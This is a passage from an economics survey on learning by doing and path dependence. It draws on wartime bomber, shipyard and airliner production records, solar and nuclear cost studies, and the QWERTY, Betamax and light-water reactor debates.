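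Mill owners who ran their paper machines faster probably gained more from the extra output of a plant they were stuck with than from saving labour. A machine running at 800 feet per minute needed about the same crew as one at 400, so doubling the speed halved the labour per ton. But in 1915 direct labour was only 10% of the cost of newsprint and book paper, so this would have cut the cost by about 5%, which is too little for expensive labour alone to explain the higher speeds well.

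The direction of technological change shifted in the 1930s. Between 1931 and 1935 the market for paper shrank, publishers demanded better quality, and American mills had so much spare capacity that they installed no new machines. A trade journal remarked that individual mills had little incentive to run faster. An equilibrium economist could explain this shift, since extra output had lost its value. But the equilibrium account would not explain the order of the earlier changes, or why they took the form of additions to old machines. Cohen's framework still includes economic incentives, since he presents it as a theory of induced innovation set in historical time.

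### What separates the two accounts

The deepest disagreement is about what people know. Investors in Arrow's growth model foresee future wages correctly. Dosi thinks real innovators cannot maximise anything, because they learn what a choice leads to only after making it. Arrow conceded much of this at Teece's roundtable. He said a carmaker cannot sell cars for delivery in five years, partly because nobody can yet specify what those cars will be. Markets for future goods are therefore missing, though the standard results of equilibrium theory depend on them.

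The accounts also differ on what happens when a price change is reversed. The chair factory with three fixed blueprints would return to its old method as soon as the wage came back down, whereas the country in the two-technique example would not. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines path dependence as a property of processes that are contingent and cannot be reversed. He relates it to non-ergodicity, which roughly means that a process's starting point never stops affecting it. The contrast is less sharp with newer equilibrium models. In Romer's and Acemoglu's models, earlier research changes what later firms can do, and its results remain when prices return to their old level.

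Equilibrium economists explain an outcome by showing that it follows from people's aims and the conditions they face. Historians must also explain how those conditions came about. Steam engines show why both approaches are worth trying. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen 2009) recounts how engineers in Cornwall developed high-pressure engines that saved a lot of fuel, while mills in Lancashire kept Watt's low-pressure engine even though people widely discussed the savings. Cornwall had to ship in its coal and Lancashire had its own, so prices explain much of who wanted the new engine, but less about how Cornish engineers managed to build it.

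Equilibrium models make definite predictions that can turn out wrong, as Romer's did about the number of researchers. The historical account makes weaker predictions, because a bottleneck indicates where engineers will look but not when they will succeed. Arrow's example was the electric car, whose makers have known for over a century that they needed a better battery. Mokyr (1997), in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?*, went further and warned that historical analogies are especially dangerous in technology, where change is cumulative and hard to predict.

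### Can history explain anything after the fact?

Critics can fairly ask what evidence would count against the historical view, because past events are so numerous that a historian can nearly always find a sequence that leads to the known result. Freeman acknowledged this difficulty in *History, Co-Evolution and Economic Growth*, where he called the almost infinite number of events the problem with history. He thought growth models missed the most important features of technical change but were still useful for organizing concepts.

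One reply, which Cohen takes from Joseph Schumpeter, is that people can understand innovation afterwards but can hardly ever deduce it beforehand, so the researcher has to investigate the mechanism in each case. Nelson made a related point at Teece's roundtable when he compared economics to geology and biology, where much of the knowledge is qualitative and explanations are often narratives. This defends history as a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two narratives that both fit the evidence.

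Dosi replied by making the same charge against the other side. When data show that firms in the same industry differ in every possible respect, he said, clever theorists assume a cost that nobody has observed and conclude that the industry was in equilibrium after all. He has a point, and Hayami and Ruttan's treatment of the Korean rice programme had the same weakness. But it is not much of a defence to show that both sides can do this.

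These mechanisms can be tested. If learning is localised, improving one technique should do little to improve others, and firms should often stay with a technique after prices have stopped favouring it. If bottlenecks direct invention, an industry's patents in the decade after 1920 should cluster around the steps that were slowest in 1920, including those that nobody managed to fix. A researcher would need to identify those steps from sources of the time before looking at the patents.

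## Evidence on whether production causes costs to fall

Economists have checked learning curves against factory records, which show what else changed in a plant while its labour per unit fell. They have also treated the Second World War as a natural experiment, an event that changes one condition much as an experimenter would. Other studies split a technology's cost into physical parts to find out why each part became cheaper.

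### Inside a bomber factory

Mishina chose Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle because it made almost nothing but B-17 bombers, for a single customer, over a few years, which left little time for general technical progress to affect the results. The five bombers delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. An ordinary learning curve fits the monthly data well, with a learning rate of 27.9%. But its estimates stayed too high or too low for months at a time, especially in 1944, which suggests that the curve left something out.

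Several of the usual explanations for falling labour hours don't fit Boeing's bomber production. Boeing had 96% of its wartime investment in the plant in place by the end of 1942, yet the factory, which was equipped to build 75 airframes a month, eventually built 362 a month. Boeing made more than 1,500 engineering changes to the three main versions of the bomber, but these mostly added armament and so made the airplane harder to build. The company also had little earlier experience, having built only about 2,100 airplanes in the previous quarter-century, most of them smaller and simpler.

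Boeing's workers did not become more skilled either. Experienced men joined the armed forces or became supervisors, and the company hired whoever was available. The number of women at the plant rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant reached its best performance, many of its workers had held a factory job for only a year or two.

Airplanes did move through the building faster. The average time from entry to exit fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The number of unfinished airplanes in a plant equals its monthly output times the months each one spends inside, so an output of 362 a month would have meant about 536 unfinished bombers at the old speed, compared with about 174 at the new speed. Boeing divided the work into smaller subassemblies so that more crews could work on an airplane at once, and parts that fitted properly saved a great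 deal of rework. Mishina concludes that the managers who ran the production system did most of the learning, and that workers gained mainly by spending less time waiting, moving things and correcting mistakes.

He then compared three measures of experience: elapsed time, cumulative output, and the highest monthly output the plant had reached so far. The highest monthly output explained labour hours best, and once he included it, cumulative output explained almost nothing more. After production peaked in March 1944, cumulative output kept growing, but labour hours per airframe stopped falling and then rose, reaching 21,357 in December.

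If this is right, a factory learns little from a steady order for 50 bombers a month after it has reached that rate, however long the order lasts, and much more from an order that forces it up to 200 a month. But the evidence for preferring peak output is limited. While production was expanding, the plant's peak and current output were almost the same, so their effects can be distinguished only in the last nine months of the data. Boeing was converting the plant to the larger B-29 in those months, and Mishina acknowledges that the confusion could have hidden some continued learning.

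### How much did the shipbuilders learn?

American yards built large numbers of Liberty ships, a type of standard cargo ship, during the Second World War. Rapping (1965) thought the yards were an unusually good place to look for learning because the product and the mass-production methods were new, the workers had never built ships, and the managers had succeeded in other industries but were also new to shipbuilding. He attributed the large fall in labour per ship to what individuals and organisations learned from production. When he included cumulative output and elapsed time in the same equation, only cumulative output mattered.

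His list of favourable conditions is also a reason for doubt, because mass production requires equipment. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records to measure investment in the yards, which earlier studies had no data on. Including investment changed the estimated rate of learning. According to Lafond and colleagues, labour productivity had improved mostly because the yards had more capital.

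Suppose that labour per ship falls by half while cumulative production grows eightfold. The progress ratio is 79%, close to Wright's. If new cranes and welding equipment would by themselves have cut labour by 30%, experience accounts only for the fall from 70% to 50% of its original level, and the progress ratio due to learning is 89%.

Thompson also found that the yards had gained some of their productivity by sacrificing quality. An earlier draft, which concentrated on a large yard called Calship, measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. If a ship took fewer hours to build because its welds were worse, the drop in hours overstates the fall in the cost of building a ship of the same quality.

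This is strong evidence against Rapping's estimate, but demand may still have lowered costs, since the yards bought the equipment because they had orders for hundreds of ships. A government that orders in bulk may get cheaper ships this way even if nobody learns much, although it should count the equipment as part of the price.

A. D. Searle, who compiled much of the wartime shipbuilding data, found that the rate at which labour requirements fell varied more between yards than between types of ship within one yard. Differences in management are a plausible reason, and a plot of the whole industry's output against its labour would hide them.

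### Forgetting at Lockheed

The ordinary learning curve cannot show a firm getting worse at production, because cumulative output never falls. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar programme, in which the firm clearly did get worse. Lockheed built 250 of these airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the labour hours for each one. Annual production varied between 4 and 42 airplanes, a much wider range than in a typical military programme.

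The first 112 airplanes followed an ordinary learning curve with a learning rate of about 30%. By then an airplane took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first, but after that the hours went up. A strike in late 1977 cannot explain the increase well, because production was already very low when the strike came and the hours reached a second peak more than two years after it.

Benkard's explanation is that a firm's experience wears away unless production replaces it. In his model

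experience this month = δ × experience last month + output last month

where δ is the share of experience that survives a month. The ordinary learning curve is the case where δ is 1. His estimate of δ is 0.96, which means that only about 61% of a firm's experience survives a year. Adding this one number to the equation reduced the sum of its squared errors from 12.9 to 2.9.

Forgetting limits how much orders for airplanes can reduce labour hours. If a firm builds 3 airplanes a month and loses 4% of its experience each month, its stock of experience levels off at 3/0.04, or 75 airplanes, where the monthly gain equals the loss. Labour hours then stop falling, even if the firm goes on to build 500 airplanes. Benkard's estimates imply that hours fall by 35% to 40% with each doubling of surviving experience, so a year without any production would raise the labour needed for the next airplane by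 roughly 40%.

He also estimated how much experience carries over from one version of the TriStar to another. In 1978 Lockheed started to make a version with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment. Only about 70% of the experience from the older versions applied to it, even though the company built them all in the same plants. A factory that switches to a new version can therefore have less relevant experience even as its cumulative output grows.

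To guard against reverse causation, Benkard used influences on demand that Lockheed could not control, such as world income and oil prices. But he had no records of who worked on each airplane, so he inferred forgetting from the pattern of output. Lockheed's union contract makes this inference plausible. When the company hired or laid off workers, seniority rules could cause as many as ten job changes for a single opening, and each worker who moved had to learn a new task. However, any other problem that arose in a slump and took years to fix would look much the same in his data.

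Estimates of how quickly producers forget can be fragile. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had estimated that only about 3% of a wartime shipyard's knowledge survived a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) returned to the original records, allowed for changes in the mix of ships, and found a much lower rate of forgetting that may well be zero. His result concerns ships and doesn't change the TriStar estimate, but forecasts for other industries should probably not include forgetting without separate evidence.

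### Where a car plant keeps what it learns

Benkard thought that Lockheed's experience was mostly in its workers. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) could test this idea in another industry. They followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one production year, just after the company had redesigned the car and reorganised the plant. Unlike in the shipyards, new machines could not account for the improvement, because the equipment stayed essentially the same throughout the year.

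The study measured defects instead of cost because the speed of the line depended partly on demand. Average defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in the first eight weeks, then gradually to about 10. Defects fell by about 19% with each doubling of cumulative production. Adding a time trend did not weaken this result. With cumulative production held constant, defects if anything rose slightly over time.

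The plant started a second shift seven weeks after the first. The new workers had spent only a week watching the first shift, yet they had slightly fewer defects than it did from the beginning. If the knowledge had been held by the first shift's workers, the second shift should have started with high defect rates. Worker absences also made little difference. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the plant kept most of its knowledge in its equipment and organisation. They cannot completely rule out that the first shift passed on everything it knew in that week, but this would not explain why the second shift did better.

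When the plant introduced the second and third versions of the car, defects on each started high and had to come down again. Introducing the third version also raised defects on the first by almost 30% for a few weeks. Cumulative production of all cars is therefore a poor measure of experience, even within one plant.

A fifth of the assembly stations produced more than 80% of the defects, and quality audits suggest that the most serious faults declined fastest. People seem to have found problems and chosen which to fix. Production gave managers information about the defects, but they still had to act on it. Early learning at the plant was also probably faster than it would be in an established factory, since both the car and the production process were new.

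### War as a natural experiment

Studying a single factory can show how learning works, but not how much of the fall in an average product's cost is due to production. Lafond and colleagues tried to measure this using data on American military output in the Second World War, the closest thing to the ideal experiment Clancy describes.

Cost had little influence on how much the military ordered. The US Army had 189,839 men when war broke out in Europe in September 1939, and more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 price was one of twelve criteria for awarding contracts. By March 1942 there were three: speed of delivery, keeping the best facilities for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion in war "is not low costs but victory".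 The government could also do little to reward the cheapest producers, because most factories were running near full capacity.

Reverse causation was therefore a minor problem. To separate experience from time, Lafond and colleagues assumed that

C = C(0) × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where Z is cumulative production including an estimate of what firms had made before the war, t is the month, b is the learning exponent and a is a steady monthly fall in cost that has nothing to do with the product's own output. In monthly changes this becomes

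change in log C = −a − b × change in log Z

Suppose that cost falls by 2% a month regardless of production (a = 2%), and by a further 0.2% for each 1% growth in cumulative production (b = 0.2). In a month when cumulative production grows by 20%, cost falls by about 6%. In a month when it grows by 2%, cost falls by about 2.4%. Both a and b can be calculated by comparing the two months. Steady peacetime growth seldom provides such contrasts, but war production rose steeply, levelled off and fell.

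Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours needed to build each vehicle kept falling more or less continuously. If cost had depended on the current rate of output, as simple economies of scale would imply, the hours should have risen again when output dropped. The B-17 followed the opposite pattern, but Lafond and colleagues report that Mishina's B-17 result does not generalise to their data.

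They assembled three datasets. One has 152 monthly series on labour hours, mostly for aircraft, with some for ships and for vehicles from Ford's archives. Another has an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The last has price indices for War Department contracts. The learning rates below allow for a time trend:

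| | Monthly fall | Monthly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 20.1% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 7.4% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 3.5% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time each explain roughly half of the decline in costs, with experience more important for labour and time slightly more important for total cost. Monthly output had hardly any effect once both were included. These results are the best available evidence that making more of a product lowers its cost, because they do not depend on a single plant or kind of good.

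It is also much less encouraging for buyers than an 80% curve. If only experience affected cost, a learning rate of 20% would halve a product's cost once cumulative production had grown about 9-fold. Production would have to grow about 24-fold at a rate of 14%, and nearly 700-fold at 7%. Labour hours may fall faster than total cost partly because factories replace workers with machines, as the shipyards did.

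### What could still bias the wartime result

The data are weakest on production before the war. Nobody knows how much of each product firms had already made, so Lafond and colleagues estimated it by category. American factories had built about 60,000 airplanes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed that earlier production of every aircraft model equaled 20% of its wartime output. For the P-61 fighter, with 680 built, this meant adding about 136 imaginary earlier airplanes. Under other reasonable assumptions, the time trend often accounts for more of the fall in costs, though its share stays below about 70%.

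The estimates also cannot account for research, because monthly research spending on each product is not available. Federal research grew very fast during the war. If it lowered costs, the estimated effects of experience and time are probably both too high. Research into better weapons could instead have raised the cost per unit, which would make the estimates too low. Lafond and colleagues do not claim to know whether experience lowered costs through practice, research or something else that grew along with production.

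Demand was not perfectly independent of cost either. A supplier who did well could expect more orders, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar airplanes. But the government could renegotiate most large contracts to leave the producer with a "fair" profit, usually between 5% and 13%. Firms therefore gained less from cutting costs than in an ordinary market, and may have tried less hard to do so.

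The contract data are less reliable than the labour data. With a time trend included, the effect of experience on contract prices is not quite statistically significant, and it disappears if each branch of the War Department is given its own trend. The effect on labour hours remains under the same test. Products also varied a great deal. Prices at the Quartermaster branch, which bought clothing and other common goods, rose during the war, perhaps because manufacturers had long made such goods and had little left to learn.

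For labour hours, the time trend amounts to a fall of more than 20% a year, far faster than ordinary technical progress in peacetime. Some of this fall probably resulted from mobilisation, as firms borrowed methods from each other and the government paid for new plants. Lafond and colleagues looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to the equation, and found no consistent effect. Still, the time trend only measures how fast costs fell regardless of the product's *own* output, and that fall might have been slower without the war.

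It is hard to say how far the result applies outside wartime. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs, and the Air Force sent finished airplanes to separate centres for modification, whereas most technologies that governments want to support today go through many designs. Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that wartime mass production did little for the American economy afterwards, because the country never again made that mix of goods at those relative prices. This argument is compatible with the estimates, since making bombers can lower their cost without helping anyone make other goods, but it weakens the case for expecting large benefits outside the product that the government buys.

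### Taking a cost apart

In an engineering breakdown, an analyst writes a product's cost as a formula, finds out how each quantity in the formula changed, and divides the total fall in cost among them. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 and produces 100 watts, and a later one costs $60 and produces 150 watts. The cost per watt has fallen from $1 to $0.40. On a logarithmic scale, the higher output accounts for 44% of the fall and the cheaper panel for 56%. Because the analyst doesn't need to regress cost on cumulative production, two trends that happen to coincide cannot mislead them.

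Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) applied this method to solar modules in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*. Almost a quarter of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 came from higher efficiency, meaning that modules turned a larger share of sunlight into electricity. This was the largest single contribution, and many smaller changes made up the rest, including cheaper silicon and larger factories.

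Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Public and private research mattered most over the whole period. After 2001 economies of scale became nearly as important, while learning by doing contributed less than either. They think policies to expand the market still played a key part, mainly because a larger market gave firms a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

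The physical part of such a breakdown is fairly reliable, since engineers can measure the efficiency of an old module. Assigning each change to research, scale or learning takes more judgement. If a technician notices a fault on the production line and a laboratory then finds the remedy, the analyst has to decide whether to count the improvement as learning or research. And because a breakdown only describes what happened, it doesn't show how much research firms would have done with fewer customers.

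The parts of a technology's cost can follow different trends, so it helps to examine them separately. *Historical costs of coal-fired electricity and implications for the future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2011) splits the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States from 1882 to 2006 into the price of coal, the efficiency of plants, the cost of building them and several smaller items. Construction costs fell between 1902 and 1970, rose until about 1990 and then levelled off. The price of coal went up and down without a long-term trend.

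The price of coal therefore sets a minimum price for the electricity, which rises and falls with the coal market. Suppose that fuel and construction each cost 3 cents per unit of electricity, and construction gets 20% cheaper with every doubling of cumulative output. After five doublings, construction costs about 1 cent, but the total has only fallen from 6 cents to about 4, and it can't go below 3 unless plants burn less coal or coal gets cheaper. An experience curve fitted to the early decades would not have shown this limit, because the costs that could fall still made up much of the total then.

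### When costs rise with experience

France built its nuclear reactors under conditions that should have favoured learning. A single state-owned utility ordered a long series of reactors with standardised designs, and regulation was stable. But in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Grubler found that real construction costs per unit of capacity rose substantially over the programme, which he called negative learning by doing.

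Grubler lacked the utility's accounts for each reactor, so he reconstructed the costs from public records. In 2012 the French national audit office published construction costs, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. They found that costs had risen, but by less than earlier studies estimated, and that there was some learning among reactors of the same size and type. The programme as a whole became more expensive largely because the utility moved on to larger and more complicated reactors.

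Reactor costs can fall within each type while rising from one type to the next. Suppose that three reactors of one type cost 100, 95 and 90, and three of a later type cost 130, 124 and 118. The average cost rises from 95 for the first type to 124 for the second. An experience curve fitted to all six would show negative learning, although the builders of each type were improving. The audit figures fit this explanation better than the idea that experience itself raised costs. But electricity customers still have to pay for the later reactors, so the rise matters for policy whatever its cause.

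### Comparing the results

Evidence from factories, wartime production and engineering breakdowns of costs all indicates that production often helps to lower costs, but usually by less than the raw slope of a learning curve implies. It also suggests that experience is specific to a particular design, since some of what was learned from earlier production did not carry over to Lockheed's shorter airliner, the new versions in the car plant or the larger French reactors.

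The studies appear to disagree most about the size of the effect. Experience explains about half of the fall in cost in the wartime data, while learning by doing is a minor cause in the solar breakdown. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Lafond and colleagues count anything that grows with a product's own output as experience, including research and investment that the orders led to. Kavlak and colleagues put most of those gains under research and scale. A government needs the broader measure to know whether buying more will lower the price, and the narrower one to choose between purchases and research grants.

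Studies disagree about what happens when production falls. Labour hours per unit rose for the B-17 and the TriStar but kept falling for Ford's armoured car, and estimates of how much knowledge the shipyards lost range from nearly all of it within a year to none. Evidence from the car plant suggests a factory may lose less in a slump if it keeps its knowledge in procedures and equipment than if it depends on particular workers. Nobody has yet tested this across enough factories to know whether it explains the disagreement.

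## Evidence on whether early history decides which technology wins

If making more of a product lowers its cost, even by less than the raw learning curve implies, a technology that sells well early will get cheaper and sell more. A rival that would have been better in the long run may never find enough buyers to improve. Economists who take the historical view think some familiar technologies won this way. Their critics doubt that the losers were better, and expect that when a better technology exists, someone will make money by promoting it.

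### Arthur's two kinds of buyer

The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote the standard model of such a contest. He circulated it as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, but both types get more from a technology that more people have already adopted. With made-up numbers, the value to the next buyer might be:

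| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R buyer | 100, plus 2 for each earlier sale of A | 61, plus 2 for each earlier sale of B |
| Type S buyer | 81, plus 2 for each earlier sale of A | 100, plus 2 for each earlier sale of B |

Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, when their old machines wear out. They cannot wait, and later improvements do not help them. At first every R buys A and every S buys B, so A's lead moves up or down by one with each sale, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. If A gets 10 sales ahead, its lead is worth 20 to a buyer, which outweighs the 19 by which S buyers prefer B, and everyone buys A from then on. Likewise, if B gets 20 sales ahead first, everyone buys B from then on.

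One of these must eventually happen. By the usual formula for coin-toss games, A wins two times in three, and the contest lasts 200 buyers on average. B wins the other third, even though A is the better choice for the whole population, with a starting value that averages 90.5 across the two types, compared with 80.5 for B. Someone who knew every number in the table could not predict the winner, because it depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive. Every buyer picks the technology that is better for them when they buy, so B can win without anyone making a mistake.

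A small subsidy for A might decide which technology wins if it is paid before either has won. Once B has won, a subsidy of that size has no effect, and the subsidy needed to persuade a buyer to choose A grows by 2 with every further sale of B.

Early history can decide which technology wins only because each sale makes a technology more attractive. If sales made it less attractive, as when a country uses up its best dam sites for hydroelectric power, buyers would switch to whichever technology was behind and the two would share the market. Arthur also noted that both may survive if learning runs out. He thought mule and ring spinning shared the cotton industry, rather than one locking out the other, because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton.

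Stronger learning brings lock-in sooner. If each sale added 4 instead of 2, leads of 5 and 10 would be enough for lock-in, which would occur after an average of only 50 buyers. Robin Cowan found the same tendency in simulations for his thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, where stronger learning also made the inferior technology more likely to win. This is probably because his buyers discover how good a technology is by trying it, and early lock-in leaves less time to find out.

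### A contest between two learning curves

Arthur's result applies directly to learning curves. Suppose technology A costs 100 for the first unit and follows a 90% curve, while B costs 200 and follows an 80% curve. Buyers who compare current prices always choose A, and each purchase makes A cheaper. But if both were produced in equal numbers, their unit costs would meet at about 54 after about 59 units, and B would be cheaper from then on. After about 206 units, buyers as a group would have spent less in total by buying only B than by buying only A.

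Neither technology in this example is a network technology, and nobody gains from using the same one as their neighbour. Ruttan's claim that path dependence holds only for network technologies therefore seems too narrow.

The example also shows how a company might avoid the wrong outcome. If nobody has bought A yet, its price is still 100, and B's cost falls below 100 at its ninth unit. A company that owned B could sell the first eight units at a loss of about 270, keep its price just under 100, and recover the money by about unit 24. If it waited until A had sold 100 units, it would have to beat a price of about 50. It would then lose about 1,630 on the first 76 units and not recover the money until about unit 245. Someone could therefore prevent lock-in cheaply at the start, but only if they owned B and knew how steep its curve was.

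### The keyboard dispute

The best-known real case is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) asked why computers still have a layout designed for typewriters that jammed.

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on his typewriter in 1867. Its typebars struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and tended to clash. If one stuck, the machine kept printing the same letter until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the clashes. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. Its mechanics made further changes, including moving the R to the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from that row alone.

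QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The QWERTY typewriter cost $125 and nearly bankrupted the business that made it, and there were probably not many more than 5,000 in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rivals soon found ways to avoid the problem of jamming typebars. Some replaced the typebars with a rotating wheel or sleeve of type and used a layout called "Ideal", which put the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row. Those letters can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY too.

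David attributed this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Because manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply and typists could not easily retrain, manufacturers adopted the layout that typists already knew.

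David compared these choices to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. In the simplest version, the colours settle into an unpredictable mixture. One colour takes over completely only when the advantage of being ahead is strong enough, and David thought it was strong enough in the case of typewriters.

All of this could be true even if QWERTY were a good keyboard. David argued that the market had standardised on the wrong one, citing the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the faster typing it allowed had covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

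Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard was superior to QWERTY weak. The Navy study measured the progress of its Dvorak and QWERTY groups in different ways, and the Navy's expert on such studies was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who had designed the keyboard. In a 1956 experiment for the US General Services Administration, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. With further training, they improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who were also getting extra practice. Later ergonomic research found little advantage for Dvorak's layout.

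Liebowitz and Margolis were right about Dvorak's layout. It may be slightly faster for someone who learns it first, but the evidence does not show a gain large enough to make up for an experienced typist's retraining within ten days. David's account of how one of several workable keyboards became the standard still holds up. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, checked disputed points in that history using basic probability and text searches, and found strong support for David. But he later came to see QWERTY as an efficient answer to the problems of its time, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for two widespread misconceptions about the keyboard.

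### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the dispute comes from using one term for several claims. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated them in 1995:

- **First degree.** An early choice has lasting effects, but it does no harm. A country that drives on the left has lost nothing by not driving on the right.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
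- **Third degree.** A better option was feasible and people knew enough to choose it, or could still switch at a net gain, but they do not.

They argued that first- and second-degree cases are common and fit easily into standard economics, since any economy inherits equipment and mistakes from its past. Only the third degree implies that markets fail, and they thought writers often made it look plausible with evidence for the other two. In the example of two learning curves, lock-in to A is second-degree if nobody knows B's slope, and third-degree if someone knows it and B still loses.

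Arthur's 1989 article gave a simpler example with one kind of buyer. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 1 more for every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, so everyone does, although B would be worth more than A if each had more than 30 adoptions. Liebowitz and Margolis asked what the buyers are assumed to know. If they all know the payoffs and expect a large market, and everyone benefits from later adoptions, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, nobody has made an avoidable error. Third-degree lock-in requires that buyers see only the next payoff and that someone else knows B is better but cannot profit from that knowledge.

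This is a good objection to Arthur's example, but people with foresight may still choose the worse technology. Suppose each of 100 adopters gets the final payoff, which is 20 if all choose A and 34 if all choose B. Someone who expects the others to choose A will also choose A, because the only user of B would get 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, as they were for the petrol and electric vans. Arthur found that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse.

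Liebowitz and Margolis had a better answer, based on ownership. A landowner in a promising district can offer the first firms low rents and recover the money from the firms that follow. A patent owner can likewise charge early buyers less and recover the money from later ones, like the company that sold eight units of B at a loss. This works less well for something nobody owns, and little stops rivals from copying an unpatented method once the pioneer has paid to improve it.

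Their main case was the contest between Betamax and VHS, two home video formats, which other writers had used as an example of lock-in. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and faced almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and recorded for one hour. JVC's VHS was technically very similar but used a larger cassette with more tape. When RCA brought a four-hour VHS machine to the United States in the summer of 1977, it outsold Betamax within months, even though Zenith had cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, just below RCA's $1,000. Each side soon matched the other's improvements, but VHS kept its longer playing time.

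Betamax therefore lost its early lead to a rival that offered something buyers cared about, which is the opposite of the usual story. A better format might not have beaten VHS as easily ten years later, when millions of households owned VHS tapes and most video shops rented them.

### David's reply

David thought the argument about QWERTY's efficiency had become a distraction. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he pointed out that a process can have several equally efficient outcomes, and that a historian would still want to know why one of them happened. To show path dependence, a researcher must identify a moment when several lasting paths were open and show that the factors that decided between them had little to do with the consequences that interest economists now. The researcher does not have to show that the winning technology was worse than the alternatives.

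Standard theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win where users benefit from each other's choices or where learning makes the leader cheaper. David therefore also argued that once a historian has shown that such conditions existed, anyone who thinks the best technology won should have to prove it. His point about theory is fair, but it doesn't entitle the historian to assume that an inferior technology won, and David had claimed in 1985 that one did.

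The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a better keyboard. David called this circular, because what is profitable for one firm, given past events, may differ from what would have been best for society from the start. He is right in general, and the country in the earlier example of localised technical change also had no reason to switch. But McCloskey's question is a good test of the ten-day claim, because a firm that recovered its training costs in ten days would profit from switching whatever other firms did, even if many of its typists left within the year.

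David's better point was that the cost of a bad choice includes everything people later spend dealing with it. His clearest example was the millennium bug, which came from storing years as two digits. Each firm put off the repair, and he expected the total bill to reach $300 billion. McCloskey thought this was small relative to the world economy, so the two were far from agreeing on what would count as important.

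Laboratory evidence supports the sceptics. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), by Jane Takes On History, cites experiments published in 2009 by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, in which no market stayed with an inferior product. However, a few people in a laboratory can coordinate more easily than thousands of typists and employers who never meet.

### Submarines and nuclear reactors

David offered nuclear power as a stronger case than keyboards. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) traced their dominance to the US Navy, which chose the design for submarines and paid for much of its early development. When a civilian market appeared, light water had a large head start. By the time alternatives such as gas-cooled reactors were ready, utilities and manufacturers had committed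 to light water.

This meets David's test for path dependence well. The Navy wanted a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, a requirement that power stations don't have. American manufacturers then sold several early plants at a fixed price and lost money on them, much as the owner of technology B would have. So an owner who is willing to take early losses can also entrench a technology that was already ahead.

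It is much less clear whether light water was the wrong choice. Cowan relied on engineers' judgements that other designs could have been better, but no other design received comparable investment, so nobody knows what one would have cost if it had. Britain did keep building gas-cooled reactors, and its later ones suffered long delays and large cost overruns. In the French light-water programme, costs fell only modestly among similar reactors and rose from one type to the next, so learning in construction was probably too weak to explain the lock-in. Utilities may have valued the experience of operators, suppliers and regulators more than any fall in building costs. On the available evidence, the lock-in looks like path dependence of the first or second degree.

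### Shocks that history did not choose

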